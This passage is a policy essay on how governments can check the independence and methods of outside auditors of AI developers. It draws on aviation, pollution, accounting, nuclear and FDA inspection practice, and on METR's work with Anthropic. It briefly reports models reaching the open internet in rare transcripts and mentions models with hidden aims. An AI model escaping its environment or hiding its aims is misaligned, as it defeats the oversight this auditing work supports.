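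The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of letting a company's own employees check its work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of aircraft certification to manufacturers' employees. At Boeing, a unit of about 1,500 people did this work, and about 45 FAA officials oversaw them. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

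*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House of Representatives' transport committee, found that several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had known since 2012 or soon after that a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. They did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived possible undue pressure from the company.

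These employees depended on Boeing for their careers. They had better access than any outside auditor could expect, so a lack of access does not explain the failure. The FAA still had good reasons to delegate, since it could never have hired enough engineers to do all the work itself, and flying had become much safer over the decades in which it delegated. Congress kept the system after the crashes, but a law of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and penalises managers who interfere with them. Governments that rely on developers' internal safety teams could ask for similar protections.

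METR's staff do not work for Anthropic, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants with comparable ties, such as having lived with or dated the people they audit, would generally count as conflicted.

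The career ties are just as close. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and its staff include former Anthropic employees, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds similar links among the assessors. For example, a METR board member used to advise Transluce, so an official may not be able to treat agreement between the two organisations as two separate pieces of evidence.

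One decent reply is that few people know how to test a frontier model and most of them learned at a frontier company, so a government that excluded everyone who did would get auditors who are independent but easy to fool. Another is that METR has published conclusions critical of Anthropic. In October it found that the company's argument about misalignment was not enough to rule the problem out. In November it concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating.

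This record is good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic in public, but weaker evidence that it would press a damaging point hard enough to end the relationship. METR itself says that, in its work with the four developers, its dependence on good relations with companies led it to offer them a silent exit and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a government deciding which of them to buy from would want such comparisons.

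### Who pays

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since the 1990s, a court order has required factories there with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test whether different rules would make the audits more honest (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

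Their experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random selection of the auditors' readings, which they called back-checks.
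- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspiciously large number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not simply come from finding more honest firms.

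A rough calculation shows how much this would help an official. If 59 of 100 factories break the limit and auditors never accuse an innocent one, then under the old system they report 7 violations and pass 93 factories, including 52 that break the limit. A factory with a clean audit therefore has a 56 per cent chance of breaking the limit, barely less than the 59 per cent an official would assume without an audit. If the new rules remove 80 per cent of the false passes, about 10 remain alongside the 41 correct passes, and the chance falls to about 20 per cent.

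Factories under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the biggest polluters accounted for most of the reduction. They presumably expected the regulator to act on a truthful report. The regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

Because the researchers made all the changes at once, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from central payment, random assignment or the back-checks. AI audits are also harder to check than chimney emissions. An engineer can repeat a chimney reading with a standard instrument, but two competent teams may reasonably disagree about whether a model is hiding something. Some parts of the experiment would still transfer well. A government could draw the auditor by lot from a list of four or five qualified organisations, pay it from a levy on developers, and have a second team repeat some of its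 tests. Siegel-Singh suggests that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by relying on donations. It raised $71 million in six months and says it takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates, or from their employees. But donors may have a stake in those companies. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that METR's funding ultimately depends on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation holds shares in Anthropic. Protos has not checked the claim. The head of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that Bass names as one of the links between Moskovitz and METR, replied that the shares did not go to his organisation.

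Even if the claim is true, it is unclear which way the money would push METR. Many of its donors give because they think advanced AI is dangerous, and they might prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. An official can deal with this by asking each auditor to list its major donors and those donors' holdings in AI companies.

AI companies also pay auditors in kind. They give METR access to models and large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for use. The Hugging Face inquiry alone used about $400,000 worth at OpenAI's expense. An auditor that upsets a developer could lose the tokens and the chance to do the next audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind California's auditor laws, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A fixed term of several years that only the government can cut short would remove this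 pressure. Central payment would not remove it if the developer could still refuse to readmit the auditor.

Business ties create a more familiar conflict. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after a huge accounting fraud. Among the AI auditors, Accenture is working with Anthropic as an evaluator and also has a commercial partnership to sell services that use its models. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Neither fact shows that the auditors' work is biased, but a government could reasonably ask for an auditor with less to gain from a good relationship with the developer.

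### What the auditor may publish

Before the autumn announcements, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to Reuters. Anthropic later became more flexible and now has three tiers of evaluator. First-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact parts of their reports, but they may criticise the redactions in public. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August report, is in the first.

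A favourable first-tier report is therefore weak evidence by itself, because the public might never have seen an unfavourable one. METR's work with the four developers raises the same doubt, because METR offered companies the option to leave silently. A fifth company could have joined, disliked what METR was finding and left without any reader knowing. An official can remove most of this doubt by requiring every audit to be announced when it begins.

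Redactions are harder to deal with because some are justified. The most important example is METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR studied results from unreleased models, records of training and computing use, and internal surveys. It concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

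Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk that worried METR. He also said that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions, many of which matched his own.

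Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's objection that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. This matters more because much of the hidden evidence allows several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to fit it together. Another expert might reach a different figure from the same data, but none has had the chance to examine it.

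Anthropic let METR publish an awkward conclusion, which is somewhat reassuring. The company's chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down, and the report showed his own company accelerating. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Investors may like to hear that a company's research is going twice as fast, so an official should not treat the finding as an admission against the company's interest.

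McCandlish's argument is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from a government that can protect them. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, wants Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. A government would do better to settle its access to the report before the audit starts. The contract could give a few cleared officials the right to read the complete report, at the company's offices if necessary, and require the auditor to state publicly which conclusions depend on redacted evidence.

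METR's terms with Anthropic already include a version of that last requirement. Anthropic can demand redactions from METR's embedded team only in categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about the company's systems. The arrangement will deserve more trust than its terms alone justify if the team publishes its first assessment with few redactions and some criticism.

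### Who checks the auditor

AI auditors have begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It has also published an open letter on evaluators who work inside companies. In the autumn, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for evaluators to have full editorial control and the same access as a company's own safety staff.

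*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in AEF-1. Its employment check misses evaluators who recently left the company they are evaluating, used to consult for it or have a pending job offer from it. It is lenient about family and friends, and it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access as a reward. Several of these gaps would be easy to close. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, recommend a waiting period for anyone who moves between a developer and an auditor in either direction. This would temporarily exclude some of the best-qualified people, so a government might start with a one-year wait and lengthen it as the profession grows.

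Financial auditing has a stricter system. After the frauds at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Auditors may not own shares in their clients. The partner in charge has to hand the audit over to another partner after five years, and senior members of the audit team have to wait a year before taking a top financial job with the client. The client still pays the auditor, but a committee of the client's independent directors does the hiring.

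The board's inspectors reopen selected audits and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. They found too little evidence in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. For the four largest firms, the rates were 26 and 20 per cent. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the board deliberately picks many risky audits, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. But accountants have agreed standards, professional exams and more than a century of practice, and they know that an inspector may reopen their files. AI auditors have none of these, so an official should expect their work to contain at least as many gaps.

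Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, a nonprofit whose standards the government approves and which can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would have to protect its independence as carefully as the auditors protect theirs. From 2015, the accounting firm KPMG hired staff from the oversight board and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to review. Its partners rechecked some of those files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and for staff cheating on internal training exams. An inspector of AI auditors would recruit from a much smaller pool of experts, many of whom would hope to work for an auditor or a developer later. It should therefore tell as few people as possible which audits it plans to review, and make its staff wait before they join firms they inspected.

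## Deciding how much to inspect, and when

Even an auditor working inside the company cannot read everything. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had far more material than they could read. Someone has to decide how many records to check, how often to inspect, and whether to give the developer notice. Nuclear inspectors and drug regulators have worked on the same decisions for decades.

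### How many records to read

Suppose a developer made 200 release decisions last year, each of which required a safety check, and skipped the check in six of them. The auditor does not know this and wants a random sample that will probably include at least one of the six. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses an approximation for problems of this kind:

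n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here n is the sample size, N is the number of items on the list, d is the number of bad ones, and β is the risk the inspector will accept of missing all the bad ones. Each bad item has an n/N chance of being sampled, so the chance of missing all d is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

A sample of 20 has a 53 per cent chance (0.9^6) of missing all six bad decisions, so it finds at least one about 47 per cent of the time. To find one 95 per cent of the time, the auditor has to read about 79 decisions. That figure comes from the IAEA's shortcut, and the exact calculation gives 78. Krieger and Burr compare the two methods in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

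| Bad decisions among 200 | Sample for a 50% chance of finding one | For 80% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 160 | 190 |
| 2 | 59 | 111 | 156 |
| 6 | 22 | 48 | 79 |
| 20 | 7 | 16 | 28 |

A longer list requires only a slightly larger sample if the share of bad items stays the same. If the developer had made 2,000 decisions and skipped 60 checks, the auditor would need to read 98 decisions, only 19 more than before. But if it had skipped only six checks, the auditor would need to read about 787.

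Since nobody knows d in advance, the auditor has to choose it. The IAEA bases d on harm, setting it to the number of items a state would have to take to get roughly enough material for one bomb. In AI, a single skipped check could be enough to cause harm. The auditor would then set d to 1 and, as the table shows, have to read nearly everything. The auditor could read less by checking every file on the few most capable models and sampling the rest. This would also address a weakness in the formula, which treats all items as equal. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* studies a state that takes material from as few containers as possible. If some containers hold more than average, the state needs fewer of them, and the usual sample may be too small.

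NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, warns importers' inspectors that a clean sample can never prove a pest is absent, only that infestation is below some level with a stated confidence. It commonly sets that confidence at 99 per cent for plants meant for planting and at 80 to 95 per cent for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers, presumably because a pest on a living tree can spread. Likewise, if 79 sampled release files are all in order, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the developer skipped fewer than six checks.

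Even that conclusion assumes that the auditor can recognise a skipped check and has a complete list of decisions. If the auditor notices only half of the skipped checks they read, because the paperwork looks normal, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 79 falls to 73 per cent, and the auditor needs to sample about 158 decisions to restore it to 95 per cent. An incomplete list is worse, because if the developer left off the six decisions with skipped checks, the auditor could read the other 194 and find nothing.

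### How often to visit when the developer can respond

The sampling formula treats the bad items as fixed, but a company that expects an inspection may change its behavior. Game theorists study this with inspection games, which model an inspector with limited resources and someone who may gain by breaking the rules. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes the inspector's aims as deterring violations and, failing that, detecting them as surely and as soon as possible. The field grew out of arms control in the 1960s and now covers auditing, insurance and pollution, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

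In the simplest version, a developer gains g by cheating if nobody catches it and loses L if somebody does. An inspection takes place with probability p and catches a cheat with probability q. Cheating is then worth (1 − pq)g − pqL on average, so it does not pay if:

pq ≥ g/(g + L)

With g = 10, L = 40 and q = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.2, so p must be at least 0.4, which means the auditor has to inspect at least two cases in five. An auditor whose inspections catch every cheat would need to inspect only one in five.

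Small penalties make deterrence impractical. Suppose skipping a test lets a developer release a month early and gain $100 million. With New York's top fine of $3 million, pq would have to be 97 per cent to deter this, and no auditor catches 97 per cent of cheats. With the EU maximum of $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion, pq need only be 14 per cent, so if q is 0.5 the auditor would have to inspect 29 per cent of cases. At that q, if the penalty is smaller than the gain, cheating pays even when the auditor inspects every case. A government that cannot raise fines can still raise L, for example by refusing to buy the model until the developer has repeated the test under supervision.

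Deterrence does not prevent honest mistakes, because an engineer who forgets a check has not weighed the odds of being caught. The first formula is therefore the better guide for negligence. Successful deterrence also leaves inspectors with little to find, which makes their budget easy to cut. Writing the inspection rate into the law or the audit contract makes such cuts harder.

Fixing the number of visits also creates a problem, because the developer can cheat safely once they are used up. Von Stengel (2014) extends a classic game by Melvin Dresher in which the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to cover. Suppose the auditor has one surprise visit a year, which always catches a cheat in progress, and the developer can cheat once, with g and L still at 10 and 40. The auditor's best plan is to visit in the first half of the year with a probability of one in six, and otherwise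 in the second. Even then, the developer can gain 1.7 on average by cheating.

A lottery that gives each half-year its own one-in-five chance of a visit eliminates that gain, with an average of only 0.4 visits a year. After a visit in March, the developer knows that the chance of another in September is still one in five. The auditor only needs enough money for two visits in the occasional year when both draws result in one.

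### Iraq and the missing items

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors went to its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which took up not much more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). The press had speculated for years about secret work, but the inspectors had no hard information about it. Iraq was running a nuclear weapons programme, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991.

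More frequent visits to the same buildings would have made little difference. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) explains that inspectors under the old system could judge whether a state's declaration was correct, but not whether it was complete. Iraq kept submitting incomplete lists after its defeat. It also buried uranium enrichment equipment, dug it up and moved it between sites. When inspectors tracked the equipment to military camps, Iraqi personnel held them at a front gate and fired warning shots while a convoy tried to leave by the back, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

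Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's governing bodies reaffirmed that its inspectors should look for undeclared material too. Member states negotiated the detailed powers for six years before approving them in the model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997 (Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, *Additional Protocol Adopted*). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the protocol lets inspectors visit suspicious places at short notice, whether or not the state has declared them, and take environmental samples there. Inspectors also get multiple-entry visas, which make it harder for a state to delay them with paperwork.

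A state that applies the protocol faithfully can earn what the IAEA calls a "broader conclusion", that all its nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. The agency had reached that conclusion for 72 countries by the end of 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran, which had applied it provisionally from January 2016, stopped in February 2021. South Africa had invited inspectors to every site of its former weapons programme in 1993, before the protocol existed.

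An AI auditor who checks only the models on a developer's list is in much the same position as the inspectors at Tuwaitha. The contract should therefore let the auditor examine any system on the company's computers, listed or not. Records of chip use and electricity can serve the same purpose as environmental samples, since a large training run missing from the list will still show up in them.

### Announced and unannounced visits

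The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has almost always inspected American drug factories without notice, but it used to tell foreign ones up to 12 weeks ahead. Investigators complained that this made it harder to see how a factory really ran, according to *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022), by Congress's watchdog, the GAO. Notice can also help a company avoid the visit. *FDA Warns Indian Firm for Impeding Inspection* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the FDA found one manufacturer had pretended its workers were on strike, and had sent resignation letters and a photograph of a blocked entrance as proof.

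From January 2014 to August 2015, the FDA gave factories in India at most one business day's notice of inspections. The McGraw Center's *Americans Need Generic Drugs. But Can They Trust Them?* calls the results "instantaneous". The FDA ended the program partly because it had never set proper criteria for judging it, so there is no reliable measure of what the short notice added.

The agency's second attempt, which began in March 2022, was much better designed. It plans about 250 inspections with at most 72 hours' notice and about 250 with at least eight weeks' notice, all in India and China, and will compare the violations found and the time and money spent. By May 2024 the agency had started 142, of which 110 were unannounced, according to a later GAO report. Sweeney (2025), in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, put the pilot at about 61 per cent complete that October, with the evaluation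 still in progress.

The FDA has already shifted towards surprise inspections in India, carrying out 87 per cent of its inspections there without notice in its latest reported year, up from 47 per cent the year before, according to News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers*. It justifies them partly by saying that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, 24x7 reports. But that figure compares different factories in different countries, so it cannot show how advance notice affects what inspectors find.

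*Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* offers a more direct comparison, from Finnish food plants. Of unannounced inspections, 16.2 per cent ended in a C, a poor grade, compared with 6.5 per cent of announced ones. Top grades went to 37.8 per cent of unannounced inspections and 50.6 per cent of announced ones. The visits were not assigned at random, so inspectors may have chosen unannounced visits for plants they already distrusted, and in dairies top grades were slightly more common without notice. Still, unannounced visits much more often found problems that staff can fix in an afternoon. Poor marks for hygiene in storage were about nine times as common on unannounced visits, and poor marks for workers' clothing were about eight times as common.

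A developer can change a software setting even faster than that. Surprise inspections are therefore most useful for checking current conditions, such as whether monitoring is switched on, which agents are running and who can copy the model weights. They add little to a review of past release decisions if nobody can alter the records unnoticed.

Unannounced inspections also have drawbacks. The FDA sends two investigators on its unannounced pilot visits instead of one, for safety, and on one trip they found that the factory had gone out of business. Sweeney also points out that advance notice ensures the right people and records will be there. An AI auditor could check settings without warning and schedule interviews for the following week, with an order to preserve all logs from the moment of arrival. METR's team at Anthropic is already in the building, so it would not have to travel. Most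 auditors are less well placed to make surprise checks, and Brundage and colleagues include short-notice inspections only in their highest assurance level.

### What to sample in an AI company, and how long a finding lasts

The durations in this table are rough judgements, and a developer that changes its systems quickly will shorten them.

| What to check | How to choose | How to test whether the list is complete | How long a finding stays useful |
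|---|---|---|---|
| Release decisions | All for the most capable models; a random sample of the rest | Compare with the versions that customers and staff have used | Permanently, as a record of past conduct |
| Training runs | All above a set size | Compare with chip use and electricity | Until the next large run |
| Safeguards and monitoring | Unannounced spot checks | Compare with the log of software changes | Days or weeks |
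| Access to model weights | A random sample of accounts | Compare with payroll and the computers' own access records | Weeks |
| Incidents | All serious ones; a random sample of the rest | Look for incidents that outsiders reported | Weeks, as new ones accumulate |
| Agents' transcripts | Automated search, then a random sample of what the search passed over | Compare with records of computing use | Until the model or its tasks change |

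Given what happened in Iraq, the third column matters most, and the checks can be small. If a developer's incident log leaves out one incident in ten, an auditor who looks up 20 incidents known from victims or cloud providers has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. This assumes that the developer is no more careful to log incidents outsiders know about than other incidents. It probably is more careful, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a gap.

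Auditors need the automated search for transcripts because the worst events are so rare. Anthropic found that models reached the open internet in about one in 120 million transcripts. At that rate, an auditor reading at random would need about 360 million transcripts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a case. Some of the most important questions, such as whether a model has hidden aims, cannot go in the table because nobody can list those aims and draw a sample of them.

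Nuclear inspectors set the interval between visits partly by how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon, which for low-enriched uranium is about a year. The equivalent factors for AI are how quickly a safeguard could change and how soon harm could follow. Suppose a developer has a 20 per cent chance each month of changing a particular safeguard. The chance that the safeguard is still the same as when it was inspected is 51 per cent after three months and 7 per cent after a year. At that rate, an annual audit's findings about the safeguard would typically be out of date for most of the year. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Governments could require monthly audits instead, but it would be cheaper to make developers report every change and to carry out a new inspection after certain changes.

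Inspections prompted by a specific concern tend to find more problems. *Machine-learned epidemiology* (2018) tested a system that used people's web searches and locations to flag restaurants that might have made them ill. Inspectors found 52.3 per cent of the flagged restaurants unsafe, compared with 22.7 per cent of those they visited on a routine schedule. Routine inspections are still useful, because someone has to notice a warning sign before it can trigger an inspection, and a developer that knows the triggers can try to avoid them.

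The FDA combines the two approaches. For fiscal 2020 it had about 4,200 factories on its list and enough staff for 1,500 routine inspections. It reserved 450 for factories it had never inspected or had not visited in five years, and gave the other 1,050 to those with the highest risk scores. The pandemic upset this balance, and by fiscal 2022 overdue factories accounted for more than 80 per cent of planned routine inspections, which left few for the riskiest factories. AI auditors should expect something similar if they fall behind while developers keep releasing models.

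For an AI developer, the following events should each lead to a new inspection:

- The company starts using a much more capable model, including one that only its own staff can use.
- It gives agents new permissions, or weakens a safeguard or monitor.
- An outsider reports an incident that is missing from the company's log.
- Computing use jumps without a declared training run to explain it.
- Several safety staff leave at once, or one of them makes a specific complaint.
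- The company delays or refuses access.

The first two depend largely on the developer reporting honestly, so the auditor should compare the developer's reports with the log of software changes. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 30 days after discovering it, which is too slow for a trigger to be much use. The contract should set a deadline in hours for reporting serious incidents.

Not every trigger justifies a full audit. In April 2026 the FDA began testing one-day visits to lower-risk sites, which investigators can extend if they find something significant. It had completed about 46 by the end of that month, and in most of them investigators found nothing that required action (FDA, 2026). An AI auditor could respond to a weak signal, such as a modest rise in computing use, by spending a day checking the logs and staying longer only if they are inconsistent.

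## Judging whether the arrangement behind an assurance will last

Inspectors can establish how a developer works today, but many assurances concern the future, such as a pledge to delay a dangerous model or to keep admitting auditors. Whether a company keeps such a pledge depends on how it is governed, especially on who would make that decision if the pledge became expensive. Officials can study much of this without visiting the company, because developers publish their safety policies and some file documents showing who holds voting power.

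### Calm, long survival and stability

An arrangement is stable if it would keep working after a shock, such as the loss of its leader, a sudden shortage of money or a rival's breakthrough. Officials can easily mistake age or a lack of visible trouble for stability, because stable arrangements also tend to be old and free of visible trouble.

In *The Calm Before the Storm* (2015), Nassim Nicholas Taleb and Gregory Treverton argue that countries with some recent turmoil are safer bets than countries with none, using Syria and Lebanon as an example. When protests spread across the Middle East in early 2011, the Assad family had ruled Syria for four decades, and many commentators mistakenly expected its government to survive undisturbed. Neighbouring Lebanon had been through a 15-year civil war and the assassination of a former prime minister. By the end of 2013, civil war had killed more than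 100,000 people in Syria, while Lebanon had a lower rate of violent death than Washington, D.C.

An official also has to specify what is supposed to be stable, because a company can come through a crisis well by dropping the rule a government was relying on.

Five questions help to find the weak points of an arrangement:

1. Who can change the rules, what would it cost them, and how much notice would outsiders get?
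2. Would the promise survive the loss of one person or one funder?
3. What happened to the arrangement in past shocks?
4. Can insiders disagree openly without losing their jobs or their money?
5. Would anyone gain financially by breaking the promise?

The question about changing the rules comes first because its answer can make the other questions less important. If one person can cancel a promise tomorrow without consequences, the official is relying on that person's character.

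### Why quiet organisations can change suddenly

The question about dissent comes from research on why revolutions take people by surprise. In a speech in Switzerland in early 1917, Lenin predicted that men of his age would die before the revolution in Russia came. Three days before the monarchy fell, the British ambassador in the capital reported some disorders, "but nothing serious". Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, attributes such failures to preference falsification, the tendency of people to hide their dislike of their government while the opposition looks weak.

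In Kuran's model, people care about the rewards of belonging to a side and about being sincere. A person joins the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here S is the share of society, weighted by influence, that the person expects to side with the opposition, and x is how much they privately want change, from 0 to 1. F and f are the rewards for siding with the opposition and with the government, and each grows with the size of that side. N is the satisfaction of being sincere, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. As S rises, the left-hand side grows and the right-hand side shrinks, so a person may switch to the opposition once enough others have.

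The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had already called this switching point a threshold. A person's threshold for joining a riot is the proportion of the group they would have to see join first.

Kuran's best-known example has ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, because 10 per cent of the group is too few for anyone else to join. If a small grievance lowers one of the two thresholds of 20 to 10, that person joins and brings the protest to 20 per cent, which is enough for the other person with a threshold of 20. With 30 per cent protesting, the next person joins, and so on until everyone is protesting except the person with a threshold of 100. A careful observer would have seen one protester before the change and could not have noticed that one person's private feelings had shifted slightly.

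*Now out of Never* applies the same idea to the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989. By hiding how much they despised their governments, citizens gave those governments "an aura of invincibility" and misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

Some experimental evidence supports such tipping points. Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* describes a study in which a few contrarians tried to overturn their group's convention. Four contrarians in a group of 20 had no effect, but five in another group of 20 converted everyone. An official should not apply the 25 per cent figure to a company, where speaking up can end a career.

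The theory is much better at explaining surprises afterwards than at predicting them, because nobody can observe thresholds. It can attribute a regime's fall to its subjects' thresholds being close together, and its survival to their being further apart. But an official can observe some of the things that raise or lower thresholds. If a company's staff regularly criticise its decisions in public, the official can get a rough idea of how much discontent there is. The official can learn much less about discontent at a company that has threatened to take departing critics' shares, as OpenAI did until 2024.

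### What forecasters can and cannot do

Researchers have tried to predict political breakdowns from conditions that anyone can observe. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), studied civil wars, genocides and sudden collapses of government or democracy between 1955 and 2003. They took 117 cases in which a country was two years away from such an event, and compared each with three countries in the same region and year that stayed stable. They tested a large number of variables and kept four:

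- the type of regime;
- infant mortality, relative to the world average;
- armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries;
- severe state discrimination against a minority.

With these, they correctly classified more than 80 per cent of both groups. Regime type mattered most. The odds of instability in partial democracies with bitterly opposed factions were more than 30 times those in full autocracies.

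The researchers then tested whether an analyst could have used the model to forecast each year from 1995 to 2004 using only data from earlier years. They counted a country as flagged if it was in the riskiest fifth of countries.

| | Instability followed | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 |

The model predicted 18 of the 21 breakdowns, but 93 per cent of its alarms were false. An alarm raised the chance of a breakdown from about 1.7 per cent to about 7 per cent. When breakdowns are this rare, even a good warning sign is usually a false alarm. An official who finds such a sign in a developer's arrangements therefore has good reason to ask more questions, but seldom enough reason to assume that the promise will fail.

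Nobody could build a similar model for AI developers, because there are only a few frontier companies and most are young. Officials have to rely on looser lists of warning signs, such as the one Taleb and Treverton offer for countries. Their five signs of fragility, which all have obvious counterparts in companies, are centralised power, an undiversified economy, heavy debt, a lack of political change, and no record of surviving past shocks.

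The evidence for that list is weaker than Taleb and Treverton's confident examples suggest. Syria fell into war despite having a fairly diverse economy and little external debt, and despite having survived an uprising in the city of Hama in 1982. Taleb and Treverton also called the former Soviet states relatively stable a year after Ukraine's government had fallen. Goldstone and colleagues found that full autocracies were no more likely than full democracies to break down within two years, and they found no evidence that earlier instability affected the risk of further instability. Taleb and Treverton could reply that centralised states have fewer but worse crises, and that a count of crises would not capture the difference in severity. They concede that their signs can show which countries to worry about but cannot establish with confidence that a country is stable.

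An arrangement's long survival may still be some evidence that it will last. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) uses only three predictors, one of which is the number of years since the last instability.

The rule of succession, a formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns years of survival into a rough probability. If an arrangement has gone n years without a break, the chance of a break in the next year is

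1 / (n + 2)

Three years without a break imply a one in five chance of a break in the next year, and ten years imply one in twelve. The formula assumes that, before the first year, every annual risk between 0 and 100 per cent was equally likely, which is a strange assumption for most institutions. This assumption also makes the result depend on the unit of time, since counting the same three years as 36 months gives 24 per cent instead of 20.

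A more serious problem is that the formula treats all years alike. A year in which a company turned down a large sum of money to keep its promise counts the same as a year in which keeping it required no sacrifice. The formula also ignores known changes, such as a new chief executive. For a three-year-old arrangement, an official can start with one in five and then adjust it substantially based on the answers to the five questions.

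### OpenAI since November 2023

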